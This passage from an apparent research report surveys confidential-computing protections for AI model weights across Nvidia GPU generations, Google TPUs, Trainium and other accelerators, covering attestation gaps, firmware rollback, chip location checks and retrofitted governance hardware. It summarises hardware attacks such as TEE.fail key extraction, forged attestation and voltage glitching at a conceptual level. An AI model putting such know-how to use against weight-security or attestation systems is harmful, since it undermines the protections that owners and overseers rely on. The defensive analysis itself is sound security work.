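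It is less clear how much the racks protect. On the same day, Nvidia launched *Confidential Bare Metal*, a mode in which a tenant rents a dedicated machine and runs all the software on it, including the host's operating system. Sina's report does not specify whether the racks support this mode, confidential virtual machines or both. The Grace processor may prevent them from supporting confidential virtual machines. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an Nvidia representative says a new feature of Vera, the next processor, made the first rack-scale trusted execution environment possible. This suggests that Grace lacks an equivalent feature, and that the older racks are more likely to support bare metal than virtual machines.

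The mode affects which thieves the rack can stop. Nvidia says Confidential Bare Metal keeps the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary, while the tenant's own host software and administrators remain trusted. An AI developer that rents a rack can use this mode to protect weights from the cloud company, but not from its own administrators or an intruder with an administrator's password. Confidential virtual machines are meant to withstand a compromised host, which RAND tells defenders to assume at SL4.

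### Rubin's rack-scale mode

Rubin is the first generation for which Nvidia advertises a whole rack as one protected unit. Its main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. Nvidia's product page describes a single security domain that covers all these chips and the connections between them. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the rack encrypts data on every bus.

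Vera is essential to this design because it has its own confidential computing features. In Hopper and Blackwell servers with Intel or AMD processors, Nvidia has to fit its GPU into the processor maker's trusted environment. In a Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia designs the processor, the GPU and the NVLink connection between them, which is faster than the PCIe link it replaces. One tenant could then spread a model over 72 GPUs without the weights crossing an unencrypted link. If each GPU had as much memory as a B300, the rack would have more than 20 terabytes of GPU memory.

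Customers can now rent Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware. TechEdt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported the start of production in June 2026, and CoreWeave made the racks available at the start of October (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*). Google planned to make them generally available in Europe in November, according to ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026). TechEdt also lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and nine other cloud companies as adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

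None of these reports shows that a customer has run a model across all 72 GPUs in confidential mode. A chip can have a security feature before its software supports it. The B200, for example, had NVLink encryption in the silicon before the driver could use it with eight GPUs. Until someone tests a Vera Rubin rack as Yin and Wang tested the B300, the evidence for its rack-wide protection is Nvidia's own description. The product page states that the rack protects GPU memory, but none of the descriptions specifies whether it encrypts the contents or uses a firewall as Hopper does.

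Nvidia also makes two smaller Rubin systems, the HGX Rubin NVL8 and DGX Rubin NVL8, for buyers who want Intel or AMD processors. The October announcement extended confidential computing to both. They depend on the host processor much as earlier eight-GPU servers do.

### An old host can disable a new GPU's protection

Confidential virtual machines on Hopper and Blackwell servers need a main processor that supports Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, because the weights pass through host memory before they reach the GPU. AMD's original SEV encrypts the virtual machine's memory, but Nvidia recommends SEV-SNP because it also protects that memory from tampering.

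Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids for confidential containers. Intel launched Emerald Rapids in December 2023, more than a year after Nvidia released the H100. An operator that bought Intel-based H100 servers in the H100's first year therefore has processors that are not on Nvidia's list, even though its GPUs are.

The H100 also comes as a PCIe card, which an operator can install in an existing server. If that server's processor supports neither TDX nor SEV-SNP, the card still trains and runs models normally, but it can't join a confidential virtual machine. The weights are then about as exposed as on an A100. Counting the H100s in a fleet therefore overstates how many the operator can protect, so someone checking the fleet also needs to know which processor each server has.

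A server needs more than the right processor. According to Nvidia's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements*, the host checks the processor's trusted environment, secure boot, the IOMMU, memory encryption and the GPU's firmware before it starts a confidential virtual machine. The operating system must also be recent. Confidential containers, for example, need Linux kernel 6.17 or later. Nvidia cautions that support changes quickly and tells readers to treat its example configuration as a snapshot.

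### IDE and TDISP

Two newer PCIe standards remove the need for a bounce buffer. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts traffic in the PCIe hardware at each end of the link. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a confidential virtual machine establish trust in a device before admitting it to the trusted environment. The GPU can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, without copying data through a staging area.

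The GPU, processor, firmware and drivers must all support the standards. Any PCIe switch between the GPU and the processor must also be able to pass IDE traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur list Blackwell GPUs as compatible but describe only the bounce buffer for Hopper, so Hopper servers will probably use bounce buffers until they are retired.

In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described this direct path as a future feature. In May 2026, Yin and Wang found that mainstream software did not yet include it, and their B300 used bounce buffers, as Hopper GPUs had. An operator who buys a Blackwell server for its TDISP support may be able to use that feature later, but only if the server's processor and any PCIe switch also support it.

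Missing support for TDISP does far less harm than missing support for TDX or SEV-SNP, without which a server cannot run a confidential virtual machine. If only TDISP is missing, the driver falls back on the bounce buffer, which encrypts the weights in transit, so the operator mainly loses speed.

### Who controls the NVLink switches

Encrypted NVLink lets tenants share switches, but software still has to set the routes for their traffic. On a B300 server, a program called Fabric Manager does this from the host. Before a tenant's virtual machine starts, Fabric Manager selects the tenant's group of GPUs and programs the routing tables in the two NVSwitches that connect the server's eight GPUs.

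Yin and Wang found that the tenant has to trust Fabric Manager without being able to check it. A tenant can verify its own virtual machine, the identity and mode of its GPUs, and whether its NVLink connections appear healthy, but not which version of Fabric Manager the host is running, how the operator has configured it, or what the routing tables contain. An attacker who controls the host could replace the program or alter its settings without changing the tenant's attestation report.

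This is a gap in the evidence, but Yin and Wang did not demonstrate a theft that exploits it. NVLink encryption should limit the damage, since a GPU without the right key would receive only ciphertext. This depends on the keys reaching only the GPUs that the tenant has attested, which Yin and Wang did not test. A compromised Fabric Manager could still disrupt a tenant's work. Yin and Wang saw a harmless version of this when outdated information in Fabric Manager caused errors inside a virtual machine.

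On Hopper, Protected PCIe includes the switches between GPUs in attestation but leaves their traffic unencrypted. On Blackwell, the B300 encrypts that traffic but can't prove how the switches route it. Neither problem affects a tenant with a single GPU, who doesn't use the switches.

Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a separate virtual machine that tenants can attest, and having the system sign the state of the routing tables. Much of that could be done in software, so B300s already in service might benefit. Nvidia includes Vera Rubin's interconnects in the security domain, but the product page doesn't specify whether tenants can check the routing. Being able to check it will matter more on Vera Rubin, because one rack has nine times as many GPUs as a B300 server.

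### Traffic between servers

All the protections described so far end at the edge of a server or rack, but a large training run spans many of them. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 would fill 2,048 eight-GPU servers, each protected separately in Protected PCIe mode. Even with Rubin, the same number of GPUs would need 228 racks. During training, the separately protected servers or racks constantly exchange updates to the weights.

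For this, large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the main processor. That conflicts with confidential mode, which is meant to stop other devices from accessing GPU memory. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing. They separately list other missing functions that a future release might enable, so Nvidia did not appear to regard the incompatibility as temporary.

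Without GPUDirect RDMA, the GPU sends the data through the bounce buffer to the confidential virtual machine, where software can encrypt it again before sending it to the network card. The receiving server reverses the process. This can keep the updates secret, but it adds work at every step of training, and the operator has to set up the network encryption separately from the GPU's confidential mode. Yin and Wang left networking between servers for later work, so their tests don't show how well it performs on Blackwell.

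The gap is easier to avoid for inference. If a model fits on one B300 server, its weights need to cross the network only when the operator loads them, and the operator can send them as an encrypted file.

Nvidia has a faster option for Vera Rubin. TechEdt reports that DOCA, the software platform for Nvidia's network hardware, can encrypt traffic end to end at up to 800 gigabits per second. That would prevent someone who taps the cables between racks from reading the data. Whether it also stops a hostile administrator depends on who controls the network card and whether the data is already encrypted when it reaches the card. To guard against such an administrator, a model owner would need the card to be part of the attested system or the data to be encrypted before it gets there.

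### Protections by generation

The table covers Nvidia's main data center products as of December 2026. "Walled off" means that a firewall blocks the host and other devices from reading the memory, but the memory is not encrypted. The entries for Hopper and Blackwell servers assume a host processor with TDX or SEV-SNP.

| Product | GPU memory | Link to the host | NVLink | Largest protected unit | Basis |
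|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | No confidential mode | Unencrypted | Unencrypted | None | Absent from Nvidia's list of supported generations |
| Hopper (H100, H200), single-GPU mode | Walled off | Encrypted through a bounce buffer | Unavailable | One GPU | Nvidia documentation |
| Hopper (H100, H200), Protected PCIe | Walled off | Encrypted through a bounce buffer | Unencrypted, but reserved for one tenant | Eight GPUs and four switches | Nvidia documentation |
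| Blackwell servers (B200, B300) | Walled off | Encrypted through a bounce buffer; IDE and TDISP possible later | Encrypted; tenant can't attest the routing (B300 finding) | Eight GPUs | Nvidia documentation; outside test of two-GPU tenants on the B300 |
| Grace Blackwell racks (GB200, GB300) | Probably as in Blackwell servers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Support announced in October 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protected, method unclear | Encrypted, according to Nvidia | Encrypted, according to Nvidia | 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to Nvidia | Hardware available; rack-wide mode described by Nvidia |

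## What is known about TPUs, Trainium and other accelerators

Nvidia sells its GPUs to many companies and publishes fairly detailed documents about what the GPUs protect. Google and Amazon install most of their accelerators in their own data centers and publish less. Their chips still make up a large part of the installed base. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia accounted for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest.

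Google has documented extensive protections for TPUs in one of its own services. As of November 2026, its cloud customers could not use a TPU with a confidential virtual machine, but Google has announced a system that would let them. There is less public evidence about Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend.

### Google's two roots of trust

Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes two roots of trust. One of them, Titan, is a separate chip on the motherboard, between the memory that stores the firmware and the devices that start from it, such as the main processor and the management controller. Titan can reject firmware that Google has revoked, which prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw.

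Caliptra is an open-source root of trust built into the processor or accelerator itself. It supplies the chip's signed measurements for attestation. Someone with access to the motherboard may be able to tamper with the wiring between a separate root of trust and the chip it checks. Building the root of trust into the chip makes this attack harder.

Google Cloud lists TPUs among the chips that Caliptra serves but does not specify which TPU generations contain it. Google Cloud's description of confidential computing enclaves mentions only CPUs and GPUs.

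### Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for tasks too demanding for a phone. The phone sends personal data, such as messages or the contents of its screen, to a Gemini model running on TPUs. The service is meant to keep that data private even from Google.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that the service's ordinary processors use AMD's confidential virtual machines. The TPUs run on what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform", with security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Google extended its security architecture to TPU hardware with the sixth generation, Trillium. Google still runs eight-year-old TPUs, which predate Trillium, and the document does not claim this protection for them.

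A server must pass attestation before it can handle private data. Google's internal system checks the server's software, from the first code that can be changed up to the operating system, against its own reference values. Servers that pass receive credentials, which they use to verify each other before opening an encrypted channel. Nobody can open a command shell on a running server, so an administrator can't simply log in and copy its data.

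The document lists memory encryption among the defences against physical theft of data, but does not specify whether this includes the TPU's own memory. It describes encryption between servers, but not on the direct links between TPUs.

Google designed Private AI Compute to protect users' data, not model weights. The weights probably benefit too, because the same closed servers hold them while the model runs. But TPUs also run Gemini for Google's other products, and the document doesn't extend these protections to those products. A thief could look for a copy of the weights outside Private AI Compute.

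### What the outside review found

Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine its Private AI Compute service. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the examination and a public summary between April and September 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the architecture review included the TPU platform, but that review covered the entire system in 21 days. The more detailed work covered the surrounding software, such as the encrypted channels and the server that receives requests from phones. The examination therefore provides little evidence about the TPU's security circuits.

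The most notable findings received low ratings. One was a timing attack that might identify a user under certain conditions, and another would let an attacker overload parts of the service.

A finding about crash dumps is more relevant to weights. Engineers save these copies of a program's memory to investigate failures, and a dump from a model server could contain weights as well as users' data. Google had disabled the dumps, but the consultants lacked permission to check this directly, so Google crashed three programs while sharing its screen. None produced a dump. The model server still had two settings that enabled a remote version of the feature, which Google said collected information about the crash without exposing the memory's contents.

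Anderson and colleagues conclude that the service gives users strong protection from malicious insiders, but not from Google acting as a whole. Borg Prime, the system that coordinates tasks across Google's network, decides which servers receive credentials, and Google could make it approve altered software. Google also designs the chip, so it could build in a hidden way to extract data. The consultants consider these risks unavoidable for now, because techniques for computing on hidden data can't yet handle modern AI models. The same reasoning applies to Nvidia and its GPUs.

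How much this limitation matters depends on who owns the weights. Google owns Gemini, so it mainly needs protection from intruders and its own employees, which is what the service does best. A developer that puts its weights on rented TPUs may also want protection from Google. Google publishes hashes of the service's software in a public ledger, but in 2025 its attestation was still internal. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence later.

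### What customers get when they rent TPUs

Customers who rent TPUs don't get the same protection in a form they can check. Google's documentation states that TPUs cannot currently be attached to confidential virtual machines, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. In June, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) described Google's confidential computing options, and the only accelerators it named were Nvidia GPUs.

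Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists both Trillium and its successor, Ironwood, as generally available. A customer can therefore rent the generation that Google hardened for Private AI Compute, but can't put it inside a confidential virtual machine. Titan may still protect the server's firmware, but the customer has to rely on Google to keep its own administrators and any intruders away from the weights.

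Google's TPU business is growing. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports nearly 100 TPU customers, including frontier AI developers. Google Cloud advertises training clusters of up to a million TPUs.

Apple's choice of hardware is consistent with the gap. In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, its private AI service, to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company worked with Google on models that draw on Gemini technology. Yet in Google's data centers the service runs on Nvidia GPUs, with Intel processors and Google's Titan chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, identify the GPUs as Blackwell. Neither company explains why the service doesn't use TPUs, but Apple wanted outside researchers to be able to verify the service, and Nvidia's GPUs already had attestation that customers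 could use.

### TPU 8tx

On November 9, 2026, Google announced TPU 8tx, a version of its eighth-generation TPU for confidential inference. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) quotes a Google vice-president as saying that it brings hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs "for the first time". This is a reason to be cautious about Google's earlier claim that its hardened platform was comparable to a TEE.

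Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that Google's new TPU 8tx system uses the same accelerator silicon as TPU 8t, its chip for large-scale training. One of the main differences is the host processor, which is Google's own Arm-based Axion for TPU 8t and AMD's fifth-generation EPYC for TPU 8tx. None of Google's supported confidential virtual machines run on Axion, which is probably why Google chose AMD.

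According to AMD, the EPYC processor's protected environment extends to the TPU. The environment checks the TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory, similar to what TDISP is meant to do for Nvidia's GPUs. The weights stay encrypted in host memory and in transit, and hardware isolates them while the TPU is computing. TechRadar's account of AMD's description does not specify whether the TPU encrypts its own memory or whether "in transit" includes the links between TPUs.

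If the silicon is identical, an 8t server may contain a TPU that could support confidential computing but a host that can't. The operator would then need to replace the server rather than just the TPU, as with an H100 card in an old host.

Customers can't yet test any of this, because Google Cloud lists TPU 8tx as "coming soon". TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. It also cites a report linking the choice of processor to Google's schedule for testing and approving the system in 2027.

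Google plans to let selected customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centers. Google would then no longer control the building or the people with physical access to the servers. Dotson (2026) reports in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that the system's secure enclave is meant to isolate model weights as well as users' data. A developer would need attestation to check this isolation before sending its weights to such a site.

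### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's servers, including those with Trainium chips, use its Nitro system. Nitro moves networking, storage and much of the work of running virtual machines from the main processor to separate Amazon cards. A security chip protects the server's firmware. Amazon says its employees have no way to log in to the host or read a customer's memory. This should stop many ordinary insider attacks, but only if Amazon's hypervisor and cards work as described.

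Since 2025, Amazon has offered attestation for whole rented machines on its Nitro servers, including those with AI chips. Customers can use the attestation report to check what software the machine started with. Nitro, not Trainium, produces the report, so it does not provide independent evidence from the accelerator about its own firmware, memory or links.

In 2024, Amazon said it planned to extend its encrypted path for customers' data to Trainium2, which it described as having secure communication between devices. This description suggests that the chip or server encrypts some links. It is unclear how much of the plan customers can now use, or whether any Trainium generation can sign a report about itself.

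### AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend

AMD's Instinct GPUs compete directly with Nvidia's for outside buyers. For the MI350 series, launched in 2025, AMD advertises secure boot, hardware attestation and encrypted traffic between GPUs. These are important parts of a confidential mode, but a buyer also needs the GPU to block the host from accessing its memory and to work with a confidential virtual machine. AMD's claims for the MI350 don't establish that it does either.

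AMD's server processors provide the confidential virtual machine for Google's TPU 8tx and for a Google Cloud service that uses Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. But a server with AMD processors and Instinct GPUs doesn't automatically have the same protection.

Ascend-CC is a 2024 design by Huawei's researchers for the company's Ascend accelerators. Unlike Nvidia's design, it treats the entire host, including the main processor, as untrusted. The owner encrypts the model and data, and the accelerator decrypts them in memory that the host has handed over and can no longer access. Attestation covers the task as well as the device, so the owner can check that the host hasn't substituted another model or program.

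The researchers built the design and ran Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on it with little loss of speed. An accelerator like this could protect weights even in a server with an old processor, whereas the need for a newer processor is one of the main obstacles to using the H100's confidential mode. It is unclear whether Huawei has included the design in any Ascend product, so buyers cannot count on an Ascend chip having these protections.

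### Designing accelerators and buying them

A company that designs its own accelerators can set their security requirements before tape-out, when the final design goes to the factory. Google did this when it extended its security architecture to Trillium to meet the needs of Private AI Compute. A company that buys accelerators can ask Nvidia or AMD for a new circuit, but the chipmaker decides whether to include it, though a large customer presumably has more influence than a small one.

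A company that designs its own chips still faces the delay, since Google can't add Trillium's circuits to its older TPUs. It can also still depend on other suppliers. For TPU 8tx, Google needed a processor from AMD, whose security firmware Google's experts had reviewed in depth.

With TPUs and Trainium, one company both makes the chip and runs the data center, which is a disadvantage for outsiders. When a developer rents an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia vouches for the GPU and a different company operates the server. To fake the GPU's report, that company would have to find a flaw in the GPU, steal a key or get Nvidia's help. A developer that rents a TPU or Trainium chip depends on one company for both roles, and has to take that company's word where the chip offers no attestation.

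In-house chips can still be open to inspection, however. Apple designed the chips on which Private Cloud Compute originally ran, but it publishes the service's software and gives researchers access to working servers in a special mode. For Apple's servers at Google, attestation also relies on roots of trust from at least two independent companies wherever a compromised component could leak users' data, so one dishonest or hacked supplier should be unable to forge the whole report.

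### One model on several kinds of chip

Some developers run the same model on several kinds of accelerator. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. This gives it more computing power and makes it less dependent on one supplier, but the protection of a model's weights can then vary between data centers.

On a suitable Nvidia server, a developer can withhold the key to a model's weights until both the processor and the GPU pass attestation. On a Trainium server, the developer can check the software but may not get a report from the accelerator. On a rented Ironwood TPU, the developer can't use a confidential virtual machine. A thief needs only one complete copy of the weights and can steal it from wherever is easiest, so strengthening protection on the Nvidia servers does little to protect copies elsewhere.

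## What can be added or repaired after installation

Operators can't always move a model's weights off their less protected servers, so they may need to make those servers more secure. How much they can improve them depends on how deep in the machine the change has to go. The table lists the shallowest changes first.

| What changes | Who must act | How long it takes | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
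| Settings | The operator | One restart, after moving work off the server | Turns on a protection that the chip, host and software already support |
| Drivers and host software | The chip's maker or other developers write it; the operator installs it | A short maintenance window to install, but sometimes years to write | Makes existing circuits usable and fixes software flaws |
| Signed firmware | Only the device's maker can sign it; the operator installs it | A restart to install, but often months to write and test | Fixes or extends the code that runs on the device |
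| Replaceable parts, such as the network card, management controller or host board | A supplier provides the part; technicians fit it | Depends on supply and on the work of opening each server | Adds new circuits around the accelerator |
| The accelerator's circuits and boot ROM | The maker designs a new chip; the operator buys it | Years | Adds anything the new design includes, but only to new chips |

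These times apply only if the server already has everything else the change requires, and it often doesn't. In a large fleet, the operator also has to move work off the servers and restart them in batches to keep its service running.

An H100 card in a server without TDX or SEV-SNP can use confidential mode if technicians move it to a server with a suitable processor. Intel designed Emerald Rapids to fit the same socket as the previous generation, so operators with early Intel-based H100 servers may be able to replace only the processors, if the server's maker supports it. Neither step helps an A100, which has no confidential mode.

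### How Hopper's confidential modes arrived

Nvidia added Hopper's confidential modes in stages, over almost two years, to chips that customers already owned. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), it filed patents on confidential computing for GPUs in 2021 and released the H100 with the necessary circuits in 2022, but customers couldn't use them at first. The single-GPU mode became available as a private preview in July 2023 and required updating CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming GPUs, to version 12.2.

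Nvidia made the mode generally available in early 2024. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper has a general-access edition dated February 23, 2024, and an April 30 note from NAND Research (2024) linked to Nvidia's announcement. The release required CUDA 12.4 and driver version 550 or later. Nvidia had also made the mode faster and hardened the driver against attack since the preview.

Customers who rented their GPUs also had to wait for the cloud companies. Microsoft made confidential virtual machines with H100s generally available on Azure on September 24, 2024. *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) recommended them for running, adapting or training small to medium-sized models, because each still had only one protected GPU.

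Nvidia announced the general availability of Protected PCIe, the mode for eight GPUs, on April 23, 2025, according to its *Confidential Compute* page. The mode required driver version 570 or later and firmware version 1.7.0 or later. By August, Nvidia had raised the minimum firmware version to 1.8.0 in the release notes for its next driver, so an operator who had updated in April had to update again to follow the new guidance.

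An operator who installed an eight-GPU H100 server at the end of 2022 and planned to keep it for five years would have waited nearly half that time for Nvidia to offer a generally available way to protect a model spread over all eight GPUs. The server may have held valuable weights during the whole wait.

The updates could enable only features already built into the chip. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how Nvidia gradually added software support for confidential computing, which it had introduced with the Hopper architecture. The A100 can run the same driver versions, but none gave it a confidential mode, because it lacks Hopper's decryption engines and memory firewall.

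Hopper reached a similar limit with NVLink. In its announcement of Protected PCIe, Nvidia lists the removal of NVLink encryption as a change to improve performance. This suggests that Hopper could encrypt traffic between GPUs in some way, but too slowly to be practical. No later update has brought Blackwell's faster encryption to Hopper.

Blackwell's software also arrived in stages. In August 2025, the B200's single-GPU mode became generally available without the periodic key replacement that Hopper's single-GPU mode already had. Later that month, Nvidia revised its release notes to change the firmware version needed to turn the mode on. Buyers of a new generation may therefore have less protection at first than the previous generation offers, even if the new circuits are better.

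### Location checks on older chips

Nvidia's location-checking software is another test of what an update can add to older chips. It is mainly meant to help detect chips smuggled to countries such as China, not to protect model weights, but it relies on the same attestation hardware. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) describes it as optional software that Nvidia had demonstrated privately but not released.

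Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) favour an approach based on pings. A server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance. Attestation helps confirm that the reply came from the right chip and not from another machine answering for it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that such a system, backed by physical inspections, would be feasible at significant cost and produce useful leads, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

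Nvidia planned to offer its location verification software first on Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than the older Hopper and Ampere generations, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An Nvidia official said the company was examining options for Hopper and Ampere.

Nvidia made its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. The service collects measurements such as temperature, power use and errors from Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia does not list Ampere as supported. Hopper GPUs already sign attestation reports for confidential computing, so Nvidia may have left them out of the service's attestation by choice rather than because of a hardware limit. If so, Nvidia could add support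 with new software.

An operator also has to choose to install the software. Nvidia described the service in December 2025 as optional and read-only, and said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Unless a law requires the software, someone hiding smuggled chips can leave it uninstalled.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing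 and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

The draft would accept facility inspections or company statements as well as pings. Inspectors can count A100s as easily as Blackwell GPUs, so a location requirement could cover chips of any age. But if a chip lacks the circuits that protect against a hostile host, no inspection can substitute for them.

### Adding separate hardware

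If an accelerator lacks a security function, an operator may be able to add another device that performs it. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, examines this approach for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. A flexHEG would let an AI developer prove how it used its accelerators without revealing trade secrets. It would have a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and checks that agreed rules are followed, and a secure enclosure, which reveals tampering or disables the accelerator in response.

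Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to do this:

- **Integrated hardware.** The accelerator's maker builds the guarantee processor into the chip or its circuit board. This gives the best security and access to data, because attackers struggle to alter signals that never leave a chip. However, it takes years and can't help accelerators already in service.
- **Retrofitted hardware.** Another company makes the device, and technicians attach it to existing accelerators. This is quicker and depends less on the accelerator's maker, but an attacker may find the device easier to disconnect. Smugglers could also divert accelerators before anyone attaches it.
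- **Firmware.** The maker reprograms processors that the accelerator already contains. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly have between 10 and 40 small ones for tasks such as managing the chip. Secure boot protects this code better than ordinary software, but normally only the manufacturer can sign it, and outsiders would have difficulty auditing it.
- **Software.** Outside companies write programs that run in the host processor's trusted execution environment and keep a signed record of the work. They can do this soonest. The record can prove what a developer ran with the program installed, but can't prevent the developer from running something else without it.

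The parts that Petrie and Aarne consider replacing, such as the network card, also matter for protecting weights. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 has circuits for encrypting traffic, so a better card could help protect data moving between servers, which Hopper's confidential modes don't cover. Amazon already uses its own network cards in its versions of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

Some servers also put the management controller on a plug-in module, so an operator can replace it without replacing the motherboard if a security flaw requires new hardware. Replacing a flawed controller would remove one of the ways an attacker could get into the server. But the main flow of data doesn't pass through the module, so an attacker could more easily feed false readings to a guarantee processor placed there.

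A retrofitted device can also conflict with a chip's existing protections. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into a spare PCIe slot, from which it could read the accelerator's memory. Hopper's confidential mode is partly meant to block such reads by other devices. Unless Nvidia changes the mode to admit a trusted guarantee processor, an operator would have to choose between the processor and the mode. The processor could read an A100's memory, but only because the A100 doesn't block such reads, which also leaves its memory open to a compromised host.

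*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for separate hardware. It examines how rival states could check each other's large-scale use of AI chips. Features inside the chips could reveal the most about their use, but states would have to trust the chips' suppliers and might need to replace insecure chips. External devices avoid some of these problems. Both sides could examine a power meter, or a network tap that intercepts data passing between accelerators, and then attach it to chips that neither side fully trusts.

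These devices don't yet exist in the required form. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, expect that states could get around both the on-chip and the external methods until researchers make substantial progress. The strongest network taps would also be harder to retrofit because they would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

Both proposals are meant to prove how chips are used, not to keep weights secret. A device on the network path might still help protect weights by detecting or limiting a large outflow of data, as in RAND's design for a server with a capped output. This would work even with A100s behind the device. It would stop an intruder on the host from sending the weights out by that route, but not from reading them in the A100's memory. The device would also need protection itself, because it would handle sensitive traffic.

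### Firmware updates and rollback protection

When researchers find a flaw in a device's firmware, the maker can usually fix it by issuing a new signed version. But the old version's signature remains valid, so an attacker who can write to the memory that stores the firmware could reinstall the old version and exploit the flaw.

*Rollback protection* is meant to stop a device from running old firmware that has a known flaw but a valid signature. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, the device keeps a version number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher number. The maker raises the stored number after fixing a serious flaw, and the device then rejects the old firmware.

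Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that once an operator has installed firmware 1.8.0 or later for confidential computing on Hopper, rolling back to 1.7.1 or earlier is unsupported. It doesn't specify whether Nvidia merely advises against the older version or the GPU itself blocks it, and only a block by the hardware would stop an attacker.

Firmware updates can introduce new faults. Hopper firmware 1.6.0, for example, increased the risk that a GPU or an NVSwitch would disappear from the server's PCIe bus after a power cycle, and Nvidia fixed this in 1.7.0. If rollback protection prevents an operator from reversing a faulty update, the operator has to wait for the next update to fix it. This gives operators a reason to test firmware on a few servers first, which leaves the flaw that the update fixes in the rest of the fleet for longer.

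Attestation can protect a model from servers whose operators never installed the update, which rollback protection cannot do. A model owner can remove the flawed version from the list of acceptable measurements, so that the key service withholds the model's key from any server that still runs that version. Nvidia can help by withdrawing its approval of the reference values for that version. The owner has to time this carefully, because rejecting the old version before most servers have the new one could take a service offline.

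All of this depends on the hardware that checks signatures, and that hardware can have flaws too. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD's processors check updates to their microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. According to a timeline of such flaws on the Unmitigated Risk blog, the weakness allowed malicious microcode to load on machines using SEV-SNP. An attacker who can load such microcode may be able to undermine the processor's confidential virtual machines.

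Someone who holds the chip can also interfere with it physically during startup, which Petrie and Aarne warn can defeat secure boot on devices without suitable defences. In *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (November 2026), Amir reported a physical attack that re-enabled memory Nvidia had disabled in a cheaper relative of the A100. The attack is a reason to doubt that restrictions set at the factory will hold against an owner with time and the right equipment. It doesn't show that someone could steal weights this way, because it didn't involve the chip's secret keys.

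Firmware support also ends. Intel warns in its security notices that products past their "End of Servicing Updates" may receive no more security fixes. An operator that keeps a server for eight years needs support for its GPUs, host processor, management controller and network card throughout. If one maker stops issuing fixes sooner, its component could be left with a flaw that the other makers can't repair.

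### TEE.fail and server memory

The most serious recent finding for confidential GPUs concerned the host processor. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *TEE.fail*, a physical attack on servers with DDR5 memory, the type in most new servers. It requires access to the inside of the machine, but the equipment costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

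The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and from AMD SEV-SNP, even when the latter used ciphertext hiding, an extra defence. Some were attestation keys, which a processor uses to sign its reports. The researchers said they obtained some of these from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Installing every available update therefore didn't prevent the attack, and a model owner checking those machines beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

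An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report and get a key service to send a model's key to an unprotected machine.

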